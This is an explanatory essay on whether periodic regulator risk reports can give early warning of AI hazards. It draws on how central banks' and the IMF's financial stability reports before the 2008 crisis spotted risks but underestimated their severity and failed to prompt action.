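# Can periodic risk reports by regulators give early warning of AI hazards?

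## What is a periodic risk report, and what counts as an early warning?

A periodic risk report is an assessment of the dangers in one field that an official or officially mandated body publishes at regular intervals. The longest series come from central banks. Since the mid-1990s, many of them have published a financial stability report, usually once or twice a year, on threats to their country's financial system. Most of these reports were reassuring just before the 2008 crisis, and economists have since reviewed them to see which dangers the banks had noticed and how they had interpreted them. That record is the best available evidence on whether similar reports on artificial intelligence (AI) could warn of a hazard in time. A hazard here is anything that could cause serious harm, whether or not it already has.

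### What a financial stability report contains

*Central Banks and Financial Stability* (Čihák, 2007) defines a financial stability report as a publication that comes out regularly, is more or less self-contained, and covers risks across the whole financial system. Čihák wrote the definition after surveying 160 reports from 47 countries as an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The definition excludes a rating agency's assessment of a single bank and a central bank's annual report with a few paragraphs on how lenders fared that year.

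The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, is a typical example. It opened with its headline message, an overall judgement that the financial system had stayed resilient through the energy shock that followed the outbreak of war in the Middle East. Most readers and the press take away this message. The report then listed weaknesses, including stretched share prices, high government debt and a sharp rise in hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares. It went on to assess how well households, companies and banks could withstand a shock, and set out what the Bank was doing about the risks. One decision was to keep at 2% the extra capital that banks build up in ordinary times so that they can draw on it in bad ones.

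*Financial Stability Reports*, by Wilkinson, Spong and Christensson (Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, 2010), describes several kinds of evidence behind these judgements. Indicators are ratios such as household debt to national income, or a bank's capital to its assets. They show the present fairly well, though the accounts behind them may be old. Market prices, such as what investors charge to insure a company's debt, are more current. A stress test calculates the losses that would follow from a chosen bad scenario, such as a large rise in interest rates, so its reliability depends on the scenario and the model.

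The evidence for a risk report takes time to gather. The reporting lag is the time between the collection of that evidence and when someone reads the report. The *Financial Stability Report* (2026) from the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, came out on 8 May and reflects information up to 23 April, which is quick. But its table of the size of the main asset markets stops at the end of 2025, so a reader in late August saw figures that were eight months old.

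### Who writes them, and for whom

Čihák found that at most central banks a small team of four to ten people drafted the report. These teams write for banks, investors, other regulators and the general public. The case for the reports is that a central bank can see what individual lenders cannot. Each bank knows its own position but may not know that many others have made the same bet. Čihák added that publication also helps the central bank, because outsiders can find flaws in its analysis.

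He also collected the reasons central banks gave for keeping quiet: a public warning might set off the panic it describes, a central bank cannot deliver financial stability by itself, and a good report costs money. He found none of these reasons strong and knew of no report that had caused a loss of funding. But he was writing before 2008, when few reports had contained anything frightening enough to test whether a warning could cause panic.

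According to *Financial Stability Reports* (Čihák, Muñoz and colleagues, 2012), one central bank published a financial stability report in 1996, about 50 did in 2005, and an estimated 80 did in 2011. The starting date is slightly uncertain, because the text of Čihák's earlier survey gives two publishers in 1995, while his table begins with the Bank of England in 1996. About three quarters of the reports appeared twice a year, and their average length in 2009 was 92 pages. Between 1996 and 2011, the share that included stress tests rose from zero to more than half.

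The Banque de France stopped publishing its report in 2007 and kept its assessment for internal use. Ireland's central bank halted its report in 2008, and the financial crisis hit the country very hard. The United States had no such report until 2011, when the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that Congress created after the crisis, issued its first. American law specifies what the report must cover and requires the committee's chair to present it to Congress. The Bank of England must also present its report to Parliament.

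Governments and expert panels now publish similar reports on AI, which describe what frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can do and what harm might result. One publisher is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models. The financial reports have also started to cover AI. In November 2026 the Bank of England said it was more worried about cyberattacks and operational failures, partly because of advances in frontier AI. Two of the three special features in that month's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) from the European Central Bank (ECB) were about AI.

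### The crisis of 2007–08 in outline

In the years before the crisis, American lenders made many subprime loans, which are mortgages to people with weak credit records. The lenders often did not keep these loans. Through securitisation, financial firms bundled large numbers of them together and sold investors a claim on the repayments, so the original lender no longer lost much if a borrower defaulted. Banks around the world bought these securities, and many of those banks trusted the credit ratings.

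Many buyers also had high leverage, meaning they had borrowed most of the money they invested. A firm that owns $100 of assets and owes $97 has nothing left once the assets lose 3% of their value. Much of the borrowing was short-term wholesale funding, which consists of loans from other financial firms and large investors that the borrower had to keep renewing, sometimes daily.

In 2007 American house prices were falling, more borrowers were defaulting, and nobody could tell which firms held the losses, so lenders stopped renewing loans. Northern Rock, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, ran short of funding and turned to the Bank of England. The government nationalised it in February 2008. In September 2008 Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, collapsed, and the panic spread to funds that investors had considered as safe as cash. Firms that could no longer borrow had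 to sell what they owned, which pushed prices down and weakened everyone who held the same assets. Credit became scarce, and a global recession followed.

### Vulnerabilities and triggers

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis, distinguished triggers from vulnerabilities in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012). A trigger is an event that sets off a crisis, and a vulnerability is a weakness, built up over time, that turns the event into serious harm. He thought subprime losses were too small to explain the crisis on their own. By the data of the time, well under $1 trillion of subprime mortgages were outstanding in 2007, and one bad day on the world's stock markets can wipe out more value, on paper, than subprime loans lost in the entire crisis. The collapse of internet shares a few years earlier had wiped out over $8 trillion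 but led to only a short, mild recession. Bernanke's explanation was that many kinds of investor had shared the losses on internet shares, whereas the mortgage losses fell on a small number of highly leveraged firms that relied on short-term funding.

Bernanke had an interest in this argument, because a regulator who missed the subprime problem looks better if subprime only triggered the crisis. But the comparison with internet shares is valid whoever makes it, and his list of vulnerabilities includes failures by the Federal Reserve and other supervisors.

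The distinction between triggers and vulnerabilities matters for risk reports because triggers are hard to foresee. Twice a year the Federal Reserve asks people in the markets which risks worry them most. In autumn 2025 none of them named an oil shock. In spring 2026, after the war in the Middle East had begun, 70% did. Even without knowing what the next shock will be, a central bank can measure how much investors have borrowed and how quickly their lenders could withdraw funding. The Federal Reserve therefore concentrates on four vulnerabilities: high asset prices, borrowing by households and businesses, leverage in the financial sector, and funding that lenders may withdraw suddenly. These resemble the problems behind the 2008 crisis, and a list based on one crisis may suit the next one badly. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that its method may not capture risks that are new or hard to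 quantify.

Čihák's survey put the same idea into a grid of shocks and exposures. A shock that hits a system without large exposures causes turbulence. A system with large exposures is fragile if a shock is plausible but hasn't happened yet. Only a shock and large exposures together cause a crisis. Čihák found that some central banks defined financial stability as the absence of a crisis, so a fragile system counted as stable. Most used a broader definition that treated fragility as a problem, but with the possible exception of the Swiss central bank, none of them had stated which measurements would lead it to call the system unstable.

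### Spot, size, say, act

In late 2008, finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF and the newly formed Financial Stability Board to set up an early warning exercise. According to the IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010), policymakers had concluded that there were danger signs before the crisis but nobody had turned them into a warning anyone could act on. The IMF proposed that a warning should be precise, describe a serious but plausible scenario, explain what would happen if nothing were done, and lead to specific advice. The exercise takes place twice a year and, according to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* page, does not try to predict crises. Its contents are confidential, so it is not a periodic risk report.

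An early warning is a statement that names a hazard and how bad it could be, and reaches someone able to act while there is still time. Issuing and acting on one takes four steps. The regulator has to spot the hazard, estimate how much harm it could do and, where possible, how likely that is, and then report this plainly where readers will see it. Finally, someone has to act.

Suppose an inspectorate publishes a report every spring on the dam above a town. In the first year, the inspectors do not examine the eastern end of the dam, where water has begun to seep through, so the report omits the hazard. In the second year, they find the seepage but underestimate the danger, because they assume the reservoir is half empty and conclude that a breach would flood only a few cellars. In the third year, they redo the calculation for a full reservoir and arrive at 3,000 flooded homes, but the figure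 is on page 61, and the mayor reads only the opening, which says the region's dams are in good condition. In the fourth year, the figure is in the first sentence and alarms the mayor, but only the electricity company can lower the reservoir, and it wants another survey first. The report has improved every year, but the town is still in as much danger as it was at the start.

The seepage is a vulnerability, and a week of heavy rain would be the trigger. Nobody in the story needs to forecast the rain.

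Keeping the steps apart matters because they fail for different reasons and need different repairs. Better instruments would have helped in the first year but not in the third. A reviewer who checked only whether each report mentioned the hazard would also pass three of the four. The evidence from finance has this problem too. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that four European central banks had generally identified the risks that mattered in the crisis but had underestimated its severity. The banks therefore generally succeeded at the first step and failed at the second, and it is easy to quote only half of that finding.

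### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a harm that followed an early warning, and a miss is a harm that came without one. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not occur even though nobody acted to prevent it.

The last clause of that definition is the hardest to apply. If the electricity company lowers the reservoir and the dam then survives a storm, the warning has worked, but the record shows a warning and no flood, just as it would after a false alarm. Telling the two apart means working out what would have happened if the company had done nothing, and for a financial system that is close to guesswork.

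Statistical work on crises tends not to account for warnings that prevent the crisis they predict. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, tests indicators such as measures of debt, and treats it as a signal when one crosses a threshold. The BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (EWIs are early warning indicators) counts a crisis as predicted if at least one signal came in the three years before it, and counts a signal as a false alarm if no crisis followed within three years. This rule ignores whether a government responded by restricting lending, so some of the false alarms may have been warnings that helped prevent a crisis.

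BIS economists set a red threshold to catch at least two thirds of past crises and a lower amber threshold to catch at least 90%. The indicators cross the amber threshold more often. In general, a lower threshold means fewer missed crises but more false alarms, so choosing one involves judging which error is worse. *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles* (Alessi and Detken, 2009) made that judgment explicit by ranking indicators according to how much policymakers mind a missed crisis compared with a false alarm.

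Written reports have no threshold, which makes them harder to score and their failures easier to excuse. Writers who list every danger they can think of will have mentioned almost anything that later goes wrong, and can cite that mention in their defence. Under the definition used here, a mention alone is not a hit. The harm counts as a miss if the report gave no idea of how bad it could be, or mentioned it where nobody with the power to act would find it.

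## What did central bank reports say before the 2008 crisis?

The Bank of England redesigned its financial stability report in July 2006, about a year before the crisis began. The staff wanted to concentrate on a few dangers and estimate how likely each was and what it might cost the banks. They also distinguished vulnerabilities from triggers, as Bernanke did years later when he explained the crisis. This design was close to what an early warning needs, so the July 2006 report gives a fair idea of how much regulators could detect at the time with a good report.

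### The six vulnerabilities

The Bank thought that investors were accepting unusually small risk premiums, the extra return people demand for holding a risky asset instead of a safe one. Asset prices would drop sharply if investors became more cautious. The United States had a very large current account deficit, and the rest of the world might abruptly stop financing it. Some companies were borrowing heavily, especially commercial property firms and businesses that private equity investors had bought with borrowed money. British households owed about 150% of their annual income after tax, up from 100% in the late 1990s.

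The other two vulnerabilities were within the financial system. A small group of very large international banks and securities firms had taken on more risk and become more closely linked to British banks. Every bank also depended on a few payment and messaging networks, such as SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks.

Other passages look even better with hindsight. Bank staff pointed out that British banks relied increasingly on wholesale funding and that many firms held securities that might be hard to sell in a crisis. They wrote that if many investors had followed the same strategy and all tried to get out, prices would fall further than in the past. This is roughly what happened in 2007 and 2008. But the Bank treated funding and hard-to-sell assets as things that could make the six vulnerabilities worse. Neither was on the list itself, although a funding problem brought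 down Northern Rock.

The Bank also mentioned some possible triggers, including bird flu, higher oil prices and political tension abroad. None of these set off the crisis, which supports its decision to focus on vulnerabilities.

The most obvious error in the Bank of England's 2006 assessment was its overall judgement. The Bank wrote that "far and away the most likely outcome" was that none of the six vulnerabilities it had identified would cause harm in the near term. Even if one did, it would be unlikely to do much damage to the banks' capital. The Bank considered severe distress at one of the huge international firms very unlikely, because these firms were profitable, well capitalised and diversified, and because investors charged little to insure their debt. Lehman Brothers, one of these firms, collapsed 26 months later. The Bank's press notice, *Balancing Risk and Return in the UK Financial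 System* (2006), began with the system's high profitability and flexibility and then mentioned the vulnerabilities.

The Bank could reply that it had not made a forecast, since it said several times that its job was to describe unlikely events that would be serious if they happened. That is a reasonable defence of its probabilities, because a single crisis can't test very well whether an event had, say, a one-in-thirty chance of happening. The defence doesn't apply to the Bank's estimates of how bad things would be, because it meant those to hold if the unlikely event did happen.

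### The £25 billion stress test

*A new approach to assessing risks to financial stability* (Haldane, Hall and Pezzini, 2007) explains how Bank staff made those estimates. For each vulnerability, the staff wrote a moderate scenario and a severe one, and worked out what the major British banks would lose over three years. They based the severe scenario for household debt on the recession of the early 1990s. In it, gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, would shrink by 1.4%, unemployment would reach 10%, and house prices would fall by 23%.

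The staff ran this scenario through the Bank's model of the economy and then through equations fitted to past data. One equation predicted how many borrowers would fall behind on their mortgages, using interest rates, unemployment, house prices and the amount of mortgage debt. The staff then estimated how much a bank would lose when a borrower defaulted, given the size of the loan and the house's current value. They projected £10 billion of extra bad loans, on household lending of £865 billion. The banks would also lose £13 billion of interest income because of slower economic growth, and would pay £2 billion more for their own funding.

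The £25 billion total equalled 16% of the banks' Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. The staff estimated a margin of error of £17 billion to £33 billion. They measured the loss against the profits the banks would otherwise have made. Those profits would probably absorb the loss, so the staff didn't expect capital to fall by 16%. They put the chance of events at least as bad as the two household scenarios at between one in ten and one in thirty over the next three years, with the severe scenario less likely than the moderate one.

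The table compares the severe scenario with what happened in Britain.

| | Severe household scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | falls 1.4% | fell by more than 4% in 2009 |
| Unemployment | peaks at 10% | peaked at about 8.5% in 2011 |
| House prices | fall 23% | fell by about a fifth |
| Commercial property prices | fall 34% | fell by more than 40% |
| Interest rates | rise to 11% | the Bank cut its rate to 0.5% |

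For an ordinary household with a mortgage, the scenario was at least as harsh as what actually happened. The staff had assumed that inflation would rise and that the Bank would raise interest rates to control it. Haldane and colleagues acknowledged that the estimated losses would have been substantially smaller if interest rates had stayed the same. Rates instead fell almost to zero, yet several of Britain's largest lenders failed.

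One reason is that the staff had imagined a recession that would then damage the banks, but the trouble at the banks came first and did a great deal to cause the recession. Northern Rock ran short of funding in September 2007, when the economy was still growing, and the government had already rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland by the time output fell steeply.

The test also left out what turned out to matter most. The staff published a grid of the routes by which each scenario could hurt the banks, with a mark wherever they could estimate the effect. The rows for markets in which nobody will buy, and for the further losses banks suffer when their own weakness damages the economy, have no marks. The staff did mark funding, but only as a cost, using past credit rating cuts to estimate how much more banks would have to pay to borrow. This couldn't describe a bank like Northern Rock, which could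 not borrow enough at any price. The staff also assumed that banks would not react to their losses, but in a crisis banks stop lending and sell assets, which makes things worse for other banks.

Bank staff openly described these gaps and asked readers to bear the missing channels in mind. But readers had no basis for estimating how much those channels might add, and the only figures available excluded them.

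The Bank also combined the vulnerabilities in two scenarios, one in which a severe supply shock caused a worldwide slowdown and one in which interest rates and risk premiums rose sharply together. Either would cost the banks about 30% to 40% of their Tier 1 capital, or roughly £45 billion to £60 billion on the Bank's figures. By the end of 2009 the government had put about £66 billion of capital into the Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds. The comparison is rough, because new capital is not the same as losses and other banks lost money too, but the Bank's worst case seems to have been the right order of magnitude. The estimate appeared on page 49, in a box about methods, while the overview mentioned only "some material erosion of capital" and called it very unlikely.

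### Who was supposed to act?

The Bank's report ended by recommending that banks test themselves against harsher scenarios, and that both banks and regulators work on standards for liquidity, the ability to meet payments as they fall due. The Bank cited an international survey which found that only a third of banks tested for trouble of their own in markets that were already unsettled. The other two thirds or so tested for the two problems separately.

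These were sensible suggestions, but the Bank couldn't make anyone follow them. Haldane and colleagues wrote that a central bank that doesn't supervise banks has few direct ways to keep the system stable and must rely on communication. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had the power to set rules for British banks, but it had published much the same reassuring judgement as the Bank. The central case in its annual review of risks, *Financial Risk Outlook 2006* (2006), was continued economic and financial stability.

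### The Bank's next reports

The Bank of England (2007) published its last pre-crisis report in April 2007. It kept the same six vulnerabilities and warned that stable economic conditions were encouraging banks to take more risk, although it still considered the system highly resilient. Investment Executive's *British financial institutions taking on greater risk* quotes John Gieve, the deputy governor for financial stability, as saying that core institutions were highly profitable and the economic outlook was favourable. But he also said that the rapid growth of markets for trading credit risk was making more firms dependent on always being able to buy and sell, which could amplify a shock such as a sudden rise in the cost of credit.

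Such a shock arrived four months later, and Gieve had described it quite well. But he had not said how likely it was or which banks would be in danger. The Bank admitted in the April report that it was much harder to judge the level of a threat than whether the threat was growing.

The Bank of England's judgement did not improve much once the crisis had begun. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, when problems with American subprime mortgages emerged, the Bank concluded that the subprime market was too small to endanger the British financial system, though it saw that investors might lose confidence in other securities. In October 2007 it acknowledged that neither the authorities nor the markets had fully anticipated how fast and how widely the risks would combine. In April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers failed, it thought that markets had probably overreacted and that a recovery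 was most likely.

### Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain

Wilkinson and colleagues compared the British reports of 2006 to 2009 with those of three other central banks. They chose countries whose central banks had a lot of experience with these reports, so the reports in their sample were probably better than most.

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, came closest to giving an early warning. Several Swedish banks had lent heavily in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, where economies and credit were growing very fast. The Riksbank identified this lending as a risk in every report from 2006 to 2009. It explained that a slowdown could cause large losses and that most of the loans were in euros, so borrowers would struggle to repay if their own currencies lost value. The Baltic economies then shrank severely.

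Stefan Ingves, the Riksbank's governor, said in 2009 that the bank had warned repeatedly about the Baltic countries and the low price of risk, and that the warnings "were not sufficiently acted upon". He was defending his own institution, but the reports support his claim that it gave the warnings. His claim about the response is less clear, because the Riksbank also tested the four largest Swedish banks against a sharp deterioration in the Baltic countries and found that they could cope, which gave a bank director reading the result a reason to keep lending. The test may have been right, since the four banks survived, but they had help from state guarantees and emergency loans, so nobody can say how they would have managed alone.

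The Riksbank also had better data than most. Every quarter since 1999, the four banks had reported how much they stood to lose if any of their 15 largest counterparties, the firms they dealt with, collapsed. The Riksbank used these figures to estimate what would happen if one of the four failed and the others recovered only a quarter of what it owed them. It found only a moderate danger. It did not fully foresee that in late 2008 all four would have trouble borrowing for longer periods at once, because foreign lenders had become nervous about banks in general. Its liquidity test had assumed that funding would become more expensive and estimated how much profits would suffer. The Bank of England had made much the same assumption.

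De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, noted in 2006 and 2007 that banks were buying complex and opaque securities in search of higher returns. In its March 2007 report, it warned that an abrupt correction, if investors turned cautious, "could result in serious market turbulence". To estimate the damage, its economists ran three scenarios through a model of the economy, including one in which house prices fell by 30% over three years. It also asked the banks to run scenarios themselves, including one about liquidity. The banks stayed profitable in these tests and most kept more capital than the rules required, so the central bank concluded that they had adequate protection.

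In the same report, the Dutch economists warned that fear and herd behaviour would have further effects in a real crisis, which were hard to measure and which the scenarios might underestimate. Wilkinson and colleagues observed that this is what happened. The central bank had given a good reason to distrust its figures, but it relied on them anyway. By the end of 2008 the Dutch government controlled nearly a third of the country's banking system, after taking over the Dutch operations of Fortis, a Belgian group that had bought part of the largest Dutch bank the year before. The central bank could not have included that purchase in its tests, because it took place after the March 2007 report.

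The Banco de España, Spain's central bank, noticed the housing booms and complex credit products in Britain and America, and saw that Spanish property lending was growing rapidly and relying more on wholesale funding. It did no systematic stress testing. In its first test, in spring 2007, it assumed that GDP would fall for four quarters, as in Spain's 1993 recession, and found that the share of doubtful loans would stay well below its 1993 level. Supervisors also received banks' figures late, which limited how far ahead the Banco de España could look.

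The Spanish record looks worse now than when Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in early 2010. They reported that one savings bank had needed a rescue and the others had survived so far, although unemployment had already passed 19%. In 2012 Spain had to borrow about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to recapitalise its banks, largely because of the property loans that the central bank had worried about.

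The same three economists extended their review to Norway in *What Can Financial Stability Reports Tell Us About Macroprudential Supervision?* (Christensson, Spong and Wilkinson, 2011) and reached a similar conclusion. They added that the scenarios central banks tested often differed from what occurred, and that some of the banks had not considered those scenarios likely. They also found that central banks had struggled to turn the concerns in their reports into timely action by supervisors.

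### Two verdicts on the same reports

Wilkinson and colleagues credited the reports with naming the risks, but the political scientists Andrew Hindmoor and Allan McConnell found few people in Britain who had been aware of the danger. Their paper, *Who Saw It Coming?* (2015), surveyed official reports, including the Bank of England's, along with speeches, newspaper editorials and parliamentary questions.

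The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they apply different tests. Wilkinson and colleagues mainly asked whether the Bank had spotted the hazards, which is the first of the four steps in an early warning. They checked whether the reports had mentioned what later went wrong, and found that most of it was there. Hindmoor and McConnell asked whether people had been aware of danger. People are aware of danger only if they believe the hazard could do serious harm, which depends on the second and third steps, estimating the hazard's size and stating it plainly. The July 2006 report passes the first test. But it said that each vulnerability was manageable and, at the front, that the system was resilient, so a member of parliament who read it carefully would have had little reason to raise concerns.

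Wilkinson and colleagues would accept most of this, since they made the same criticism about severity. The disagreement is over how much credit a regulator deserves for naming a hazard. There is a case for giving some, because anyone who had read the Bank's 2006 remarks about wholesale funding would have known where to look when markets froze in August 2007. Christensson and colleagues also argued that the reports may have helped central banks understand the crisis once it had started. This is plausible, though they found no decision that a report had changed.

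The argument for giving the reports less credit is that checking them against a list of known disasters makes them look better than they were. Wilkinson and colleagues judged that every risk the Bank of England had named, except the trade imbalances, occurred in the crisis. This is generous, because one of those risks was a failure of the payment and messaging networks, which kept working throughout. The Bank treated a long outage at SWIFT in much the same way as the collapse of one of the huge international firms, and a reader in 2006 could not have told which to worry about. Wilkinson and colleagues were also central bank staff, writing when the United States was deciding whether to have such a report, and they thought it should consider one.

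### Ireland in November 2007

Britain's reassuring overall judgement was typical. In his survey of 47 countries, Čihák found that virtually all the central banks judged their own financial system to be sound. Many were right, as plenty of countries got through the crisis without losing a large bank. But Ireland's central bank made the same judgement only months before its banking system collapsed. Because nearly every central bank came to the same conclusion, readers couldn't use it to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

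The bank had given a real warning a year earlier. According to *Central Bank warning on house prices* (2006), by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, the bank's 2006 stability report estimated that house prices were 14% too high and projected that household debt would reach 150% of disposable income by the end of that year. The report found that risks had increased, but the bank still concluded that the financial system could cope.

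John Hurley, the bank's governor, presented the next report on 14 November 2007, two months after Northern Rock had turned to the Bank of England for help. In his opening statement, *Financial Stability Report 2007*, Hurley (2007) said that risks had increased again on balance, but that the system's ability to absorb shocks remained robust. He ended by saying the system was in "a good state of health".

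Much of Hurley's argument was about property. The 2006 report had identified fast-rising house prices, fast-growing debt and heavier mortgage repayments as three domestic weaknesses, and Hurley said that all three had improved. House prices had risen by nearly 12% in 2006 but had fallen by about 3.5% so far in 2007. He welcomed the fall because the bank had worried that prices would move even further from what the economy could justify. But by his own account, average prices had only returned to their mid-2006 level, which was roughly the level the bank had called 14% too high. The vulnerability therefore remained, and the fall in prices was the beginning of the crash.

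Hurley did name the hazard that would do the most damage, which was a sharper fall in house building than the bank expected. He said this would hurt growth and jobs because construction made up a large share of the Irish economy, but he gave no estimate of how bad it could be. The bank expected house building to decline gradually, while public projects and commercial building made up part of the difference. Earlier that year, The Irish Times' *Central Bank urges robust public finances* (2007) had reported that Hurley thought a soft landing for housing most likely. It had also reported that the bank expected the economy to grow by 4% in 2008, but the economy shrank that year.

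Hurley relied mostly on what he called the usual indicators of the banks' financial health, such as profits, capital and credit ratings. He noted that Irish banks had one of the lowest rates of non-performing loans in the European Union. These are loans on which borrowers have stopped paying, and they are always rare at the end of a property boom, because someone who can't pay can still sell the house for more than the debt. The central bank had also asked the banks about American subprime mortgages, and they reported no significant direct exposure. This was reassuring only about American mortgages, and the Irish banks had lent on Irish property. Hurley also mentioned the central bank's stress tests, but did not give the scenarios or the losses.

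He did discuss funding, which the Irish banks were finding harder to get. He argued that they had a range of sources, that much of their borrowing was longer-term, and that they held plenty of assets they could pledge to the ECB for loans. He also acknowledged that unanticipated developments could affect the banks.

Morgan Kelly, an economist outside the bank, had already raised the possibility of a crash in *On the Likely Extent of Falls in Irish House Prices*, published in July 2007, four months before Hurley's statement (Kelly, 2007). The central bank may also have been more worried than it sounded. The Irish Times' *Central Bank plays down OECD fears* describes another of its stability reports from the boom years, in which the bank did not say whether property was overvalued. A memorandum suggested that the bank privately agreed with the OECD that it was. The newspaper attributed the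 bank's silence to fear that alarming predictions would prevent a soft landing.

At the end of September 2008, less than eleven months after Hurley's statement, the Irish government guaranteed the debts of the country's main banks to stop them from running out of money. The cost of rescuing them was so high that in late 2010 Ireland needed emergency loans from the European Union and the IMF.

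## Why did institutions that had listed the risks not raise the alarm?

The IMF had looked at Ireland too, and its economists pointed out that Irish banks were exposed to an overheated property market. But in mid-2006 IMF assessors concluded that the outlook was positive, and they counted the banks' varied sources of wholesale funding as a strength. Hurley told the Irish public much the same the following year. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, is the fullest inquiry into how economists can see a danger and still write a reassuring report. The office is independent of the IMF's management, and its team could read internal drafts, memoranda and minutes.

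The IMF lends to its members, 187 countries at the time, and monitors their economies. Twice a year it publishes the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covers risks to the world's financial system, and the *World Economic Outlook*, which forecasts growth. Its economists also report on each member country, usually once a year.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's evaluation, led by Ruben Lamdany and Nancy Wagner, concentrated on 2004 to mid-2007. The team asked whether IMF economists had identified the weaknesses that made the system fragile and what they had told member countries, not whether the IMF had predicted the crisis, which it plainly had not. They compared published reports with confidential briefings and interviewed staff, managers, national officials and people at other institutions. They accepted findings on which independent sources agreed and dropped outlying views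 that nothing else supported.

They admitted to using hindsight, because they cared more about drawing lessons than assigning blame. Another weakness is that people interviewed after a disaster tend to remember having had doubts. The best evidence is therefore the comments that IMF staff and directors wrote on one another's drafts at the time.

### What the IMF published from 2004 to 2007

Banerji (2010) reviewed the *Global Financial Stability Report* issue by issue in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a background paper for the evaluation. The table lists some of the dangers the IMF named in each issue, with the overall judgement beside them.

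| Issue | Danger named | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | Easy money was pushing asset prices too high, and credit risk was moving from banks to unknown holders | Markets were enjoying a "sweet spot" |
| Autumn 2004 | Investors were complacent | It was hard to see where a threat to the whole system could come from in the short term |
| Spring 2005 | A shortage of liquidity could amplify a fall in prices, and this was a major "blind spot" | The system had become more resilient |
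| Autumn 2005 | Many investors followed similar strategies based on largely untested models | The system was "strong and resilient" |
| Spring 2006 | Rising interest rates could trap American subprime borrowers in their existing loans | The likely setting for markets was "not bad" |
| Spring 2007 | Investors had built up positions that might end in a "disorderly correction" | The foundations of stability were "strong" |

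Most of the dangers in the middle column were real, but the IMF described them in general terms, without saying how large the problems were or how much damage they could do.

The *World Economic Outlook* was even more optimistic. In April 2006 the IMF described the world economy as in "an extraordinary purple patch", and a year later it judged that global economic risks had declined. The IMF's managers based most of their speeches on the *Outlook*, and as late as August 2007 they called the prospects "very favorable". In autumn 2007 the IMF became more cautious, but it still thought the big institutions had enough capital to cover losses, which it estimated at $170 billion to $200 billion. Six months later it raised its estimate to about $1 trillion, which some senior officials in rich countries called alarmist.

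The IMF did raise an alarm in these years, but about a different risk. The United States was borrowing heavily from abroad, and the IMF warned in issue after issue that foreign investors might suddenly sell their dollars, which would sink the currency and push up interest rates. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that national officials remembered little besides this warning and one about inflation. The IMF could get its audience's attention, but had used it up on a different event. When the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety and interest rates fell to new lows.

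### Rajan's warning

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, spoke to central bankers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's yearly Jackson Hole conference, which was about Alan Greenspan's chairmanship of the Federal Reserve. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, accepted that modern finance had made people better off, but argued that it had also given money managers a reason to take hidden risks.

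In the 1950s and 1960s a bank manager earned a mostly fixed salary and gained little from taking risks. A modern fund manager earns far more after a good year and loses comparatively little after a bad one, because clients rush towards winners and are slow to leave losers. This rewards managers for taking tail risks, which bring steady income most of the time but carry a small chance of a very large loss. Rajan's example was a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. The manager collects the premiums and seems to beat the competition until the borrower defaults, and by then it is too late for the clients. Managers also gain from copying one another, since those who lose money alongside everyone else can blame the crash and find another job. If many managers do both, prices rise too far and many of them hold the same hidden risk.

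Many regulators thought that securitisation had made banks safer by moving loans to other investors. Rajan pointed out that a bank that sold a bundle of mortgages usually kept the first loss, from the first few borrowers who stopped paying, and then took on riskier business with the money it had freed. By the measures he used, including the volatility of their earnings, banks were no safer than before. In past crises, sound banks had lent to firms that could not borrow elsewhere. Rajan warned that banks might not be able to do this again if lenders doubted the banks themselves. Two years later, banks stopped trusting one another, largely because of risks like these.

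He also suggested that fund managers might have to keep a tenth of their pay invested in the funds they ran until a year after they left, and that supervisors might have to look beyond banks to institutions such as hedge funds.

Rajan's warning was better than anything in the IMF's own reports because he explained how the harm would come about and told people who could act. But he gave no estimate of the losses and did not say which institutions were in danger. A strict reader would fault him for the same omission as the central banks. He also said that he was giving his personal views, that the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" was greater than before but still small, and that markets were "in extremely healthy shape".

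Rajan's audience was hostile, and he later wrote that he had felt like "an early Christian" among "half-starved lions". The Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn gave the formal reply, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper "Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?"* (2005). It set out what he called the Greenspan doctrine, the belief that in a stable economy, private interest and new technology advance the general welfare.

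The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated his argument elsewhere, but his colleagues did not follow it up. His concerns did not appear even in the *World Economic Outlook*, although he directed the department that wrote it. Speaking for himself, he had described a possible meltdown, but eight months later the *Outlook* said that a slowing housing market would probably have a limited effect on the financial sector.

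Most people told the evaluators that the IMF had thought the danger improbable, and in Banerji's account so had Rajan himself. Others said that some of the IMF's financial experts disagreed with his analysis, that bankers' pay was none of the IMF's business, or that financial risk belonged to the department that wrote the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Improbability is a poor excuse, because risk reports exist in large part to describe improbable disasters. The last explanation seems more important. The evaluators concluded that it was unclear whose job it was to follow up a warning, even one from the chief economist.

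### Shared beliefs and respect for the experts

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people to argue only within shared assumptions. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF's economists shared the assumptions that market discipline would prevent serious trouble at financial firms and that large crises did not start in rich countries.

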